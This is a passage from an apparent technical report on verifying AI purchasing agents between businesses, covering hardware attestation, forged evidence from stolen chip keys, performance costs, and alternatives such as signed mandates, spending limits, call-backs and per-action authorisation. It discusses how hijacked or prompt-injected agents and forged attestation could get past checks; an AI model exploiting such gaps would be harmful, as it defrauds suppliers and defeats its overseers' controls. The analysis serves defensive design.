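Anyone who has a Milan chip's root seed can derive its signing keys for every firmware version, so an update can't make the chip trustworthy again. They can produce evidence that shows the newest firmware, whatever the machine is running. A cautious supplier would stop relying on Milan processors for any action that could cause a large loss.

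Physical attacks are also hard to handle through revocation. The supplier can reject a chip once it learns of a theft, but forged evidence looks valid and may not reveal the theft. A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity, so old ownership statements no longer apply. Someone who still has access to the server could then repeat the attack.

The ownership statements create another delay, because Bronk and colleagues provide no way to revoke an individual statement and a wrong one may remain valid until it expires. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, but Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and suggest renewing the statements with each TCB Recovery. The supplier could set its own limit, perhaps 90 days for large orders.

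If a chip maker announces a serious flaw, the supplier should immediately cancel every unexpired passport from the affected chips, even if some have 50 minutes left. It should also reconsider how much the stored attestation evidence for completed orders proves.

A correct nonce doesn't show that the signing key was still secret at the time. AMD disclosed the flaw behind MilanLaunchy in 2021, with few details, and Shen and Qin published a working attack five years later. Others may have found one in between. In a dispute over a 2024 order from a Milan server, the stored evidence is therefore weaker than it seemed at the time. The supplier's own record of when it received the evidence matters, because a thief with the seed can produce backdated evidence today.

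### Forgery costs and the value of an action

A thief will compare the cost of forging evidence with what he can steal. If *C* is the cost of the attack, *V* the total he can take before someone stops him, and *p* his chance of success, forgery pays when

$$pV > C$$

Suppose that *C* is $5,000, including a used server and some skilled work, and *p* is one half. A fraudulent order for ten motors at $300 each has an expected gain of $1,500, so forging evidence for it would lose money on average. The order for 500 motors is worth $150,000, so its expected gain is $75,000, which is 15 times the cost.

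The attestation requirement is therefore weakest for the orders where the supplier most needs it. Small orders aren't entirely safe either, because the thief pays for the key once and can use it repeatedly. Four ten-motor orders would bring the expected gain to $6,000, and he could send them to four different suppliers, none of which would see anything unusual. Listing the buyer's processors helps because it makes a key from the thief's own server useless.

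For the largest orders, the supplier has to raise *C*. If it accepts only listed machines in a large provider's data centre, a thief must bribe or deceive people inside, and equipment becomes a minor part of the cost. Nobody has measured that cost, but it is surely much higher than $5,000. A software attack like BadFuse could still avoid most of that cost, so the supplier also has to exclude processors with known flaws that allow such attacks.

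Defenders of attestation can fairly reply that it is only one check among several. A thief with perfectly forged evidence still needs the buyer's credentials and, if the companies ship only to registered addresses, a way to collect the goods from one. According to the Ritual employee's post, every blockchain network that published a response to the physical attacks either already had controls beyond attestation or added them.

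Other checks protect against forged hardware evidence only if they don't depend on the same hardware. For example, suppose the buyer's gateway requires signatures from two finance employees. A thief who forges the gateway's evidence can also get around this requirement, unless the supplier verifies the signatures itself.

For checks that use the buyer's private data, the buyer could run two copies of the gateway, one on Intel hardware at one cloud provider and one on AMD hardware at another. The supplier would act only if both approved, so a stolen Intel key would no longer be enough to forge an approval. This works for a gateway because its fixed rules give the same answer on both machines, while two copies of a language model might give different answers about an honest order.

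## What it costs to attest every action

If the supplier demanded attestation for every price query as well as every order, there would be four kinds of cost:

- The buyer has to run its agent in a TEE, which slows it down.
- The buyer's server has to produce evidence, and a verifier has to check it.
- People at both companies have to keep the reference values current as models, prompts and tools change.
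- The supplier will refuse some honest requests, because a hash is out of date or a verification service is down.

Researchers have measured the slowdown and the evidence fairly well. Upkeep and refusals may well cost a supplier more, but there are hardly any published figures for them.

### Running the agent in a TEE

Several groups have measured how much a TEE slows down a language model. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested Intel processors and an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, tested the same type of GPU on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

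Vendors were involved in two other studies. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell confidential computing. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the vendor Scontain, tested an H200 in *EnclaveX*. The table also includes Omega, the university system that hosts several agents in one protected virtual machine.

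| Study | Hardware | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, September 2025 | Intel processors with SGX or TDX | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% in text per second, under 20% in delay |
| Chrapek and colleagues, September 2025 | Nvidia H100 | Language models | 4–8% in text per second |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, December 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 | Agents doing tasks on websites with Llama 3.1 8B | 7% per turn over virtual machines, 36% over containers |
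| Schambach and colleagues, June 2026 | Intel TDX and Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% in text per second |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Intel TDX and Nvidia B200 | Several models | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with standard software |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B | 21% and 27% in time per request |

Much of this spread probably comes from the software and the load. Asad and Grunseid found that protection barely slowed the GPU's arithmetic but did slow communication with the GPU. Handing the GPU one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the request travels over an encrypted channel. In a simulated step with about 181 separate pieces of work, the protected machine took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the software recorded the whole step and submitted it at once, the difference fell to 4%.

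The overhead depends on load because some of it is fixed per step, so it is proportionally smaller when the GPU serves many requests together. Schambach and colleagues measured the 63% overhead with one request at a time and the 35% with larger batches. A single purchasing agent with its own GPU would be closer to 63%. The vendor's figure of 1–3% is plausible, but a buyer that installs standard software shouldn't plan on it.

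The comparison also depends on what the buyer runs today. Omega's overhead is 7% for a buyer that already uses virtual machines and 36% for one that uses containers, a lighter way of separating programs on one machine. Chrapek and colleagues similarly found that an ordinary virtual machine was 2–5% slower than bare hardware, and that TDX added another 3–7%. When a model ran across two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24%, partly because the hardware also encrypts data passing between them.

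Omega's figures slightly understate the overhead, because the prototype ran without the hardware barrier between agents and without its trusted boot, and the timings leave out the work of measuring the software. Omega estimates that the missing barrier would add less than 0.03%. The main gain is that more agents fit on each server. A separate protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's design allows only about 500 on one server. Running the agents in a shared virtual machine reduced memory use to about a tenth.

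Besides the delay, the buyer needs more machines to do the same work. Wang and colleagues found that their protected machine produced 15% less text per second with the smaller model and 17% less with the larger. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected machine's lower speed. With the larger model, the protected machine also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity, so a buyer that uses 20 GPUs would rent three to five more.

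All of this applies only if the buyer runs the model itself. The purchasing agent's model runs at an outside provider, so only the harness would go into a TEE, and a harness spends most of its time waiting for the model. If the harness works for 100 milliseconds in each turn and the TEE slows it by 10%, each turn takes 10 milliseconds longer. The cost of renting the machine probably matters more than this delay. At the 19 cents an hour that the proof-of-guardrail researchers paid, a machine with a TEE costs about $1,660 a year, compared with about $90 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

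### Producing and checking the evidence

The times for attestation itself vary even more, from a few milliseconds to 15 seconds or more. A desktop computer with no TEE is at the slow end. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a system for catching cheats in online games on Linux. The system sends a TPM quote and a log of the programs the computer has loaded. An employee's laptop running a harness would be similarly slow.

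| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TDX attestation on Google Cloud | 0.05 s | Rezabek and colleagues |
| TDX attestation on the researchers' own server | 1.1 s | Rezabek and colleagues |
| Checking TDX evidence on the verifier's machine | About 0.014 s | *TEE Anchor* |
| Checking SGX evidence through Microsoft's online service | About 0.12 s | *TEE Anchor* |
| Checking AMD SEV-SNP evidence | Under 0.01 s | *TEE Anchor* |
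| Attesting Intel TDX and an Nvidia H200 together | 1.16 s | Schambach and colleagues |
| Desktop TPM, first attestation | 15 s | *TPM-Attest* |
| Desktop TPM, later attestations | 3 s | *TPM-Attest* |
| Omega: platform, model and agent | 8.3 s, 15.6 s and 1.6 s | *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* |
| Omega: one input and output | About 0.2 s | *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* |

The two TDX figures differ by a factor of 22 on the same kind of hardware. Rezabek and colleagues suspect caching or other differences in host setup, so a supplier should time its customers' machines before it sets a deadline for evidence. The H200 figure of 1.16 seconds leaves out Intel's explicit check of the evidence. The first two figures from *TEE Anchor*, whose author works for the Japanese company Acompany, are derived from the time taken by its own extra check. That check took 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, or 36%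 as long as the ordinary check, and 5.5 milliseconds on SGX, or 4.5% as long.

Calls to the chip makers take some of the time. According to *TrustMee* (2026), a verifier fetches data from Intel during the check, while a buyer with AMD hardware can attach the necessary certificates to its evidence. Nvidia's procedure involves more calls. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a verifier that checks each certificate in the chain with Nvidia's revocation service, then downloads the reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware. The supplier's verifier can cache all this data, but it will then take longer to detect that Nvidia has revoked a certificate.

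Omega avoids repeating the slow steps. It measures the platform at startup, and the agent and the model on first use, and keeps the hashes in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines the new hashes with the stored ones in a signed report. A buyer would therefore wait about 25 seconds once, then a fifth of a second per request.

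### Proof without protected hardware

A buyer without a TEE could in principle send a mathematical proof of which model ran, but in the example Grigor and colleagues cite, one such proof took 15 seconds even for a tiny network. A TEE slowed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, by 63% at worst. Proof systems designed for language models may scale better, but they would have to be far faster to suit an agent that sends 2,000 queries a day.

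People sometimes propose homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read, as another alternative. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times and note that it doesn't protect the integrity of the computation, so the supplier couldn't use it to check which model had run.

### The cost per action

The delay that attestation adds to each action is

$$c = \frac{A}{N} + v + h$$

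where *A* is the time for a full attestation, *N* is the number of actions that one attestation covers, *v* is the time to check a stored result, and *h* is the time the TEE itself adds to each action.

If we assume that *A* is 800 milliseconds, *v* is 1 millisecond and one attestation covers 400 actions (*N* = 400), the exchange of evidence adds 800/400 + 1 = 3 milliseconds per action. If the supplier requires a full attestation for every action, *N* is 1 and the exchange adds 801 milliseconds per action.

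The table repeats this with measured values of *A*. None of the studies timed the check of a stored result, so most rows use 5 milliseconds for *v*, about the time *TEE Anchor* took to check one extra chain of certificates. For Omega, *v* is the 200 milliseconds it takes to attest each input and output. This attestation gives the supplier stronger evidence than a stored result.

| Setup | *A* (ms) | *v* (ms) | Added per action, *N* = 1 | Added per action, *N* = 400 |
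|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed values | 800 | 1 | 801 ms | 3 ms |
| TDX on Google Cloud, with a local check | 64 | 5 | 69 ms | 5 ms |
| TDX with an H200 | 1,160 | 5 | 1,165 ms | 8 ms |
| Desktop TPM | 15,000 | 5 | 15,005 ms | 43 ms |
| Omega | 25,500 | 200 | 25,700 ms | 264 ms |

These figures exclude *h*, and most also exclude the messages between the two companies, which might add a tenth of a second to each full attestation.

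When one attestation covers many actions, *h* can become the largest part of the added time. If the buyer runs its own model and each turn takes four seconds, Omega's 7% overhead adds 280 milliseconds, more than 50 times the 5 milliseconds that the exchange takes on Google Cloud. The TEE would add more than a second at the 27% overhead that Wang and colleagues measured for their larger model. A supplier would therefore save such a buyer little time by speeding up the exchange further.

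### Longer sessions and older evidence

Attesting once per session removes most of the cost of the exchange, but it also lengthens the time between the check and the action. The supplier cannot choose *N* separately from this delay, because *N* is the rate of actions multiplied by the lifetime of a result. With 2,000 price queries spread evenly over the day, and the assumed values of 800 and 1 milliseconds, the trade-off looks like this:

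| Lifetime of a result | Queries per attestation | Exchange cost per query | Average age of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.4 | 577 ms | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 7 | 116 ms | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 83 | 11 ms | 30 minutes |
| 4.8 hours | 400 | 3 ms | 2.4 hours |

Raising the maximum age of an accepted attestation result from one minute to one hour saves more than half a second per query. Raising it further to 4.8 hours saves another 8 milliseconds, which no buyer would notice, and makes the average result almost five times as old. There seems to be little reason to accept results older than an hour from an agent this busy.

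The buyer can also renew its result in the background shortly before the old one expires, so that attestation takes processor time but adds almost no delay to queries. Renewing every five minutes would take 288 attestations a day, or just under four minutes of work at 800 milliseconds each. Spina and colleagues recommend checking the running software every 60 seconds by default, which would take about 19 minutes a day at 800 milliseconds per check. Li and colleagues found a similar relationship in AEGIS, where ten times as many reports took about eleven times as much processor time.

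Long sessions save no time for an agent that acts rarely, but a delay of 800 milliseconds, or even Omega's 25 seconds, hardly matters for an order that will take hours to pack.

### Rare checks still require the TEE

If the supplier demanded attestation only for changes of bank details, the buyer would avoid nearly all the cost of the exchange, because the companies would carry it out perhaps twice a year. But the buyer would probably still incur *h* all year, because a TEE can attest only software that runs inside it. If the same agent sends price queries, orders and changes of bank details, the whole agent has to run in the TEE when it sends a change, and the buyer would probably leave it there the rest of the time.

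At 280 milliseconds per action and 2,000 actions a day, the buyer's agent would work about 57 extra hours a year so that the buyer could prove two requests. The yearly rent for the protected machine would stay the same.

The buyer saves *h* only if the rare actions go through a separate attested part, such as the small gateway that checks two employees' signatures on a new account number. The agent can run on ordinary hardware, and only changes to bank details pass through the TEE. A protected virtual machine started in 18 seconds in the Omega tests, so the buyer could start the gateway when somebody requests a change and shut it down a few minutes later.

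Starting a fresh copy of the entire agent in a TEE is also possible and would take about 44 seconds by Omega's figures, but the copy would receive its task from the unprotected agent. The evidence would show that the copy was genuine, but an intruder who controlled the original could have chosen the account number it sent. A copy is therefore a poor substitute for a gateway that requests signatures.

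Some buyers already run their agents in TEEs for other reasons, such as hiding their prompts from the cloud company. They already pay *h*, so attesting every action adds only the cost of the exchange and the upkeep.

### A task with hundreds of tool calls

The number of checks grows quickly when an agent deals with several organisations. For example, a buyer's agent planning a factory refit might make 300 tool calls. Sixty would stay within the buyer's systems, and the other 240 would go to six outside organisations, including suppliers, a haulier and an insurer. Three of those 240 could cause a large loss.

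The table uses the assumed values again and supposes that one honest attestation in 1,000 fails, independently of the others.

| Rule | Full attestations | Added time | Chance of at least one false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attestation for every outside call | 240 | 192 s | 21% |
| One attestation per organisation | 6 | 5 s | 0.6% |
| One attestation from a verifier that all six accept | 1 | 1 s | 0.1% |
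| Fresh attestation for the three risky calls only | 3 | 2.4 s | 0.3% |

A three-minute delay may be tolerable for a task that takes all afternoon, but a one-in-five chance that the task stops partway is harder to accept, particularly if the agent has already ordered the machines and cannot book the haulier. The agent could retry after some failures, but not all.

The number of checks doubles from 240 to 480 if the buyer also wants evidence from the other side for each call. If 40 of the calls lead an outside organisation's agent to call another company, and that company wants fresh evidence about both agents behind the request, that adds 80 more checks. Each further link in the chain adds more than the last because there is one more agent to check.

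### Keeping reference values current

A supplier that checks the whole agent needs a current reference value for everything it measures. That list can be long. In the framework from Spina and colleagues, it covers the operating system, the hash of each packaged program, a signed inventory of the components in each package, the model's files, the system prompts and filter rules, and the data sources the agent may search. The machine fails the check if any of these doesn't match its reference value.

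In the framework, the platform's vendor supplies the values for the operating system and monitoring software. A customer cannot override them, so the supplier can use the same set for many buyers. The model's files can exceed 100 gigabytes, which makes hashing them at every start slow. Spina and colleagues avoid this by having the buyer store the weights in an encrypted form that reveals any alteration when the server decrypts them.

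*TEE Anchor* uses the processor's permanent identifier in the certificates that record which organisation manages a machine. Attestation keys change with every firmware update, so certificates tied to them would need replacing each time. Registering a machine takes about 6 or 7 milliseconds and is needed only once.

Prompts, tools and harness code still need a person's attention. At the invented rates used earlier for whole-agent attestation, each customer produces 82 new values a year. If somebody at the supplier spends half an hour on each, at $100 an hour, upkeep costs $4,100 a year per customer, more than twice what the buyer pays for its protected machine. For 200 customers, that is $820,000 a year, compared with $40,000 if they all use the same gateway product and produce only 800 changes between them.

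Requiring attestation only for rare actions also reduces upkeep, even without a gateway. A supplier that requires it for every order must approve each new version a buyer runs before the next order arrives. A supplier that requires it only for changes of bank details can wait until a buyer requests a change, then review the version running that day. Two changes a year from each of 200 buyers would mean 400 reviews. Even if each review took two hours because it covered months of updates, the total would be $80,000 a year. Buyers would have to wait a day or so for their new account details to take effect, but most could plan for that.

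### Honest requests refused

None of these studies measured how often attestation rejects an honest agent. The rate will depend on how well the companies maintain their reference values and on several design choices.

Attestation checks fail more often when the verifier depends on more online services. If every check needs three services and each is available 99.9% of the time, about 3 checks in 1,000 will fail, assuming the outages don't coincide. Failures also increase with the number of parts that have to pass. Spina and colleagues require a separate report from every GPU and fail the whole machine if one of them fails, so a server with eight GPUs has about eight times the failure rate of a server with one. With frequent reporting, a short network fault can also make a healthy server count as failed. At the default interval of 60 seconds, a two-minute fault is enough.

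If a supplier required a fresh attestation for every request, it would notice the effect even if only 1 request in 1,000 were wrongly refused. With 200 customers each sending 2,000 price queries and 20 orders a day, it would wrongly refuse about 400 price queries and 4 orders a day. If each customer changed its bank details twice a year, the supplier would wrongly refuse about one change every two and a half years.

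Sessions reduce the number of failures, but each failure affects more requests. If each result lasts an hour, one failed attestation could block about 83 price queries. Renewing early also helps here, because the buyer's server can retry several times while the old result is still valid.

Some refusals also do more harm than others. If a price query is refused, the agent can repeat it a minute later without involving anyone. A refused order may need a phone call between two companies, and if a production line has stopped for lack of the part, the delay could cost the buyer far more than the part itself.

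The supplier can measure its own rate of false refusals before it refuses any orders. Spina and colleagues describe a "learn mode" for monitoring running software, which records deviations without withdrawing trust. The supplier could run all its attestation checks this way for a trial period and count the honest orders it would have refused. If 3,000 honest orders passed without a failure, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided the failures were independent. At 4,000 orders a day, that would take less than a day. The trial should still run through several software releases, because hashes are most likely to be out of date just after a release.

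## Cheaper checks for the same actions

A supplier can get much of the protection it wants without knowing what software the buyer runs. It can check who signed a request, restrict what the agent's credentials allow, ask for proof that a person agreed, cap the amount at stake, or wait before doing anything final. None of these checks needs a TEE or a list of hashes, and companies already sell most of them to online shops.

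### Signed requests

The cheapest check is a digital signature on the request. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare, describes how this works for shopping agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. Cloudflare sits between shops and their visitors and checks the signatures for the shops.

Each agent has a public key in a directory that the card network hosts. The agent signs its requests and includes a start and end time, a nonce, and a tag for either browsing or paying. Cloudflare looks up the key, checks the times and the tag, confirms that the nonce is new, and verifies the signature. A merchant can also do this itself, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how to rebuild the signed text from the request and verify the signature with the agent's key.

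This lets the supplier keep one key per buyer instead of approving 82 new hashes a year. But a signature protects only the data it covers, which in Lohe and Allen's example is the website's name and the page address, and it stays valid for an hour. The supplier should require the signature to cover a hash of the order too, as in the attestation exchange.

The supplier can tell from a signature which company to hold responsible. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, a card network's register partly makes up for the lack of an agreement between the two sides, but it doesn't show whether the agent should have sent the request.

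### Credentials that allow very little

The purchasing agent doesn't need to change bank details to buy parts, so the supplier can give it a credential that doesn't allow such changes. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product for consumer websites that works this way. With Envoy, a shopping agent can browse and place orders but can't touch account settings or payment methods. Envoy also ties each session token to the agent's private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

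Many websites have no such arrangement, so an agent signs in with its user's password and one-time code, gets all of the user's permissions, and leaves no sign in the logs that an agent was involved. Some companies keep agents out. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from customer accounts in October.

The supplier could issue one credential for price queries and orders, and another for changing bank details. A finance employee would have to request the second, which would expire after ten minutes. Most of the time the agent wouldn't have that credential, so a thief who hijacked the agent then couldn't submit a change. Separate credentials take some work to set up but almost none afterwards.

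### Signed mandates

A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which originated at Google, defines two kinds. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

The user can sign each final purchase. If the user will be absent, the agent can work within limits agreed beforehand:

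1. The agent drafts the constraints, such as a maximum price, and includes its own public key.
2. An approval screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who signs.
3. The merchant signs the finished checkout.
4. The agent signs a mandate that contains a hash of that checkout.
5. Ordinary code at the merchant checks the signatures, the hash and every constraint.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so even a hijacked agent can't exceed the constraints in a signed mandate. If the purchasing manager had signed a mandate for orders of up to $10,000, delivered to registered addresses, the thief's order would have failed on both counts, because it was for 40 motors at $300 each, or $12,000, sent to a new address. A smaller order to a registered address would still pass, even if nobody needed the motors.

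Reuse is harder to prevent. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the agent has received a rejection, but a compromised agent can ignore that rule and show the same $10,000 mandate to five suppliers. Each supplier would see only one valid order, though the payment companies might notice the reuse. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, raised a related problem in a 2026 draft framework, suggesting that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a shared record that several companies can consult and update.

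### Limits, approval and waiting periods

Spending limits help no matter what has gone wrong with the agent. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* lets a business set its agents' permissions and spending limits in advance. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, the service enforces these limits at the point of payment. A check at that point can catch an agent that is using an outdated limit. The procurement agent that looked up its $20,000 limit once and missed the cut to $10,000 would have failed such a check if its owner had updated the limit in the service.

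The supplier can also set its own limits. If a buyer normally orders $20,000 of parts a week, a weekly cap of $30,000 restricts how much a thief can take and rarely blocks the buyer's own orders.

A request for human approval should reach the person through a channel the agent doesn't control. In one of Envoy's examples, an agent finds a flight overnight and holds the fare. The customer receives the airline, times and total by phone and approves the booking the next morning.

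Approval fails as a check if the person approving the action sees a misleading description of it. In their introduction to the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of common security risks, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions. The supplier's system should therefore write the approval message from the order, not from the agent's summary.

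People also stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work at NIST, warned of "consent exhaustion". A purchasing manager who had to approve 20 orders a day would approve about 5,000 in a working year. Approving only orders above $10,000 might reduce that to one a week.

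A waiting period gives people time to notice a mistake or fraud. The held fare is the nearest equivalent in these products, but the supplier can easily create its own. After a request to change the account that receives refunds, the supplier could keep paying into the old account for ten days and tell the contacts already on file about the request. Most buyers would hardly notice that delay, but a waiting period would be a poor choice when ordering an urgent part.

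### Commercial use in 2026

Most of these checks are on sale, but some of them have barely left the pilot stage.

| Check | Example | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Mastercard's Agent Pay | In use at Shopify's Shop Pay |
| Narrow credentials and human approval | Descope's Envoy | Announced in November, with GoFundMe and GoodRx among the early partners |
| Signed mandates | AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A live purchase of a cup of coffee with Verifiable Intent; common standards still in development |
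| Spending limits | Agent Pay for Machines | Launched in June; pilot completed in Singapore |

The entry for Shop Pay comes from The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June with support from more than 30 companies. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for its work on replacing passwords, said in April that it would use AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a basis for its standards.

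AI agents still make few purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners but hasn't disclosed how many transactions come from agents. According to research that Mastercard cited in July, agents made 0.4% of e-commerce transactions, which accounted for 0.2% of total value, so the average agent purchase was about half the size of the average e-commerce purchase.

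The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* describes a pilot that is closer to the purchasing example. Billtrust, a payments company, worked with Visa on agents that paid approved invoices through suppliers' websites. The pilot shows that the approach can work between businesses, but it is too early to judge how well these checks resist a determined thief, particularly on large orders.

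### Signed statements of fact

A mandate proves that a person agreed to an action, but the action may also depend on facts that the person never checked. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring agents to prove such facts before they take designated high-risk actions. The paper compares this to a doctor prescribing a controlled drug, where separate institutions confirm the patient's record, the absence of dangerous drug interactions and the doctor's registration, and nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

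In his model, the agent can plan however it likes but has no power to carry out these actions itself. His main example is an agent that wants to release new software:

1. The agent declares its intent to a central service, the hub. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the statements it requires.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each of three independent sources: the system that tests the code, the code-review system and a security scanner. Each source's signature covers the facts, the identifier and an expiry time.
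3. The hub checks the signatures against keys it already holds. It also confirms that the identifiers match, that no statement has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy. The tests must have passed and must cover at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved, and no review comments may remain open. The scanner must have found no critical or high-severity flaws.
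5. If the facts satisfy the policy, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a signed permission for that one action. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals any later change.

The hub refuses actions by default, and the same facts always produce the same decision, so an outsider can repeat the check. A hijacked agent can't forge a test result because it doesn't have the testing system's key. A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require.

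The supplier could use its ordering system as the hub. For a change of bank details, it could require a statement from the new bank that the account belongs to the buyer, plus signatures from two finance employees.

The contents of each statement would have to be specified carefully. In Salfeld-Nebgen's sample, the testing system reports that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code, but its statement doesn't identify the version it tested. Unless the hub ties the identifier to a version at the start, an agent could have one version tested and release another. The bank's statement should likewise include the account number.

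Attestation has a small part in this model. If a condition depends on a calculation, such as working out a drug dose, the agent can run approved code in a TEE and submit the evidence with the other statements. A zero-knowledge proof would also work.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The organisation has to decide which actions need this treatment and write the right policy. A source can sign something false or lose its key, and a fact can change before the statement expires. The model doesn't check whether the agent's request matches what its owner wants, so an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass. It also doesn't control the order of the steps before the final action.

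He expects the extra delay and engineering to be worthwhile for high-stakes actions and perhaps excessive for routine ones. That seems right, but he has built only a proof of concept and gives no performance measurements. A supplier would have to measure for itself how long each source takes to respond, and if a bank needs a day to confirm an account, most of the process would be spent waiting for it.

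### Authorising each action separately

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) separates what an agent is from whether it may take a particular action. It lists five questions a company should be able to answer about an agent: whether the company knows it exists, what it is, whether it may take this action, what happened afterwards, and what it is made of.

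In this system, a small helper program runs beside each agent and obtains a credential that lasts for minutes. The platform issues the credential based on properties the agent can't choose, including where it runs and under which account. Before each action, the agent presents the credential to an authorisation service, which checks the action and its details against the company's policy and confirms that no operator has used the kill switch. Every decision goes into a signed log that the customer can verify with independent software.

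Oswal and Cadeddu call these platform properties "attested", but their design doesn't require evidence from a chip. A dishonest buyer that runs the platform could issue a credential to any agent. An operator with enough access could also rewrite the log, although anyone with an earlier copy could detect this. A supplier that relies on the log should therefore copy it regularly.

The supplier could also ask the buyer to issue short-lived credentials only after hardware attestation. Each credential would then show that attestation had succeeded, and the authorisation service would still check every query.

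Hardware evidence would help with the fifth question, which the running system can't yet answer. An agent whose model, tool descriptions or software libraries changed yesterday would get the same credential today. Oswal and Cadeddu have tools that examine an agent's components, but haven't connected those tools to the authorisation service.

The design has other drawbacks. Every action waits for a network exchange, a policy check and a write to storage, and an outage of the service stops every agent. The helper program has been the biggest obstacle to adoption. Oswal and Cadeddu run the system only in a few private pilots and claim no measured results. They admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A supplier that uses any of these checks should regularly send a request that the check should reject.

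### Comparing the checks

The table compares how well the checks handle five faults. The first three faults resemble risks on the OWASP list. That list doesn't include a dishonest operator, probably because OWASP wrote it for companies that want to secure their own agents. "Stops" means the check normally blocks the harmful action if people carry it out properly. "Limits" means it blocks some cases or reduces the loss.

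| Check | Stolen credential | Altered agent software | Prompt injection | Exceeded authority | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Identifies the operator |
| Narrow, short-lived credential | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Signed mandate | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops | No effect |
| Spending and rate limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
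| Human approval on a separate device | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect |
| Waiting period with a call-back | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect |
| Signed statements of fact | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Separate authorisation of each action | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops | No effect |
| Attestation | Stops, if the supplier lists the buyer's machines | Stops | No effect | No effect | Limits |
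| **What only attestation adds** | Little | Evidence of the change before the action | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence of how the operator's software handles data |

Attestation can help against prompt injection or exceeded authority by proving that a rule is in force, but the supplier can often apply the same rule itself. For example, a supplier can refuse to ship to an unregistered address without knowing anything about the buyer's harness.

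Altered software is different because the cheaper checks don't detect it and only limit what it can do to the supplier. This may not matter much for an order, since a request that passes every other check is probably one the supplier can accept.

### A change of bank details

Suppose a thief sends the buyer an email that appears to come from its bank. The purchasing agent acts on it and sends the supplier a request to pay refunds into a new account. Attestation shows that the agent is running the approved software on the right machine, so the request passes.

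In a call-back, someone at the supplier phones the buyer's finance manager on the number in the original contract and reads out the new account number. The finance manager doesn't recognise it, so the fraud fails. The call would work equally well if the thief had stolen the agent's credential or altered its harness.

There seem to be no published figures comparing the two checks, so these numbers are invented. Of 100 attempted frauds, say 60 use forged emails, 20 use stolen credentials, 10 use altered software and 10 come from the buyer's own finance team. Attestation would stop at most the 30 that use stolen credentials or altered software. A call-back that caught 90% of the outside attacks and none of the inside ones would stop 81. Using both would stop up to 84, assuming the call-back was equally likely to miss each type of outside attack. Attestation alone would stop more than the call-back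 alone only if stolen credentials and altered software made up more than 81 of the 100 attempts.

The calls would also be cheaper. At 15 minutes per call, checking 400 changes a year would take 100 hours and cost $10,000 at $100 an hour. Reviewing the buyers' software for the same changes would cost $80,000 on the earlier estimate.

A careful thief might first ask the supplier to update the finance manager's phone number, then wait a month. The supplier therefore has to protect contact details as carefully as bank details. It could also require two employees to confirm the change, which would make it harder for one dishonest employee to approve it.

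### Confidential data sent to the buyer's agent

A call-back is much less useful for the confidential price list that the buyer's agent must delete after each session. Once the list arrives, the buyer's software can copy it in milliseconds. A call-back would confirm that the buyer wanted the list, and a mandate would prove that someone had authorised the request, but neither would show what the software will do with the list.

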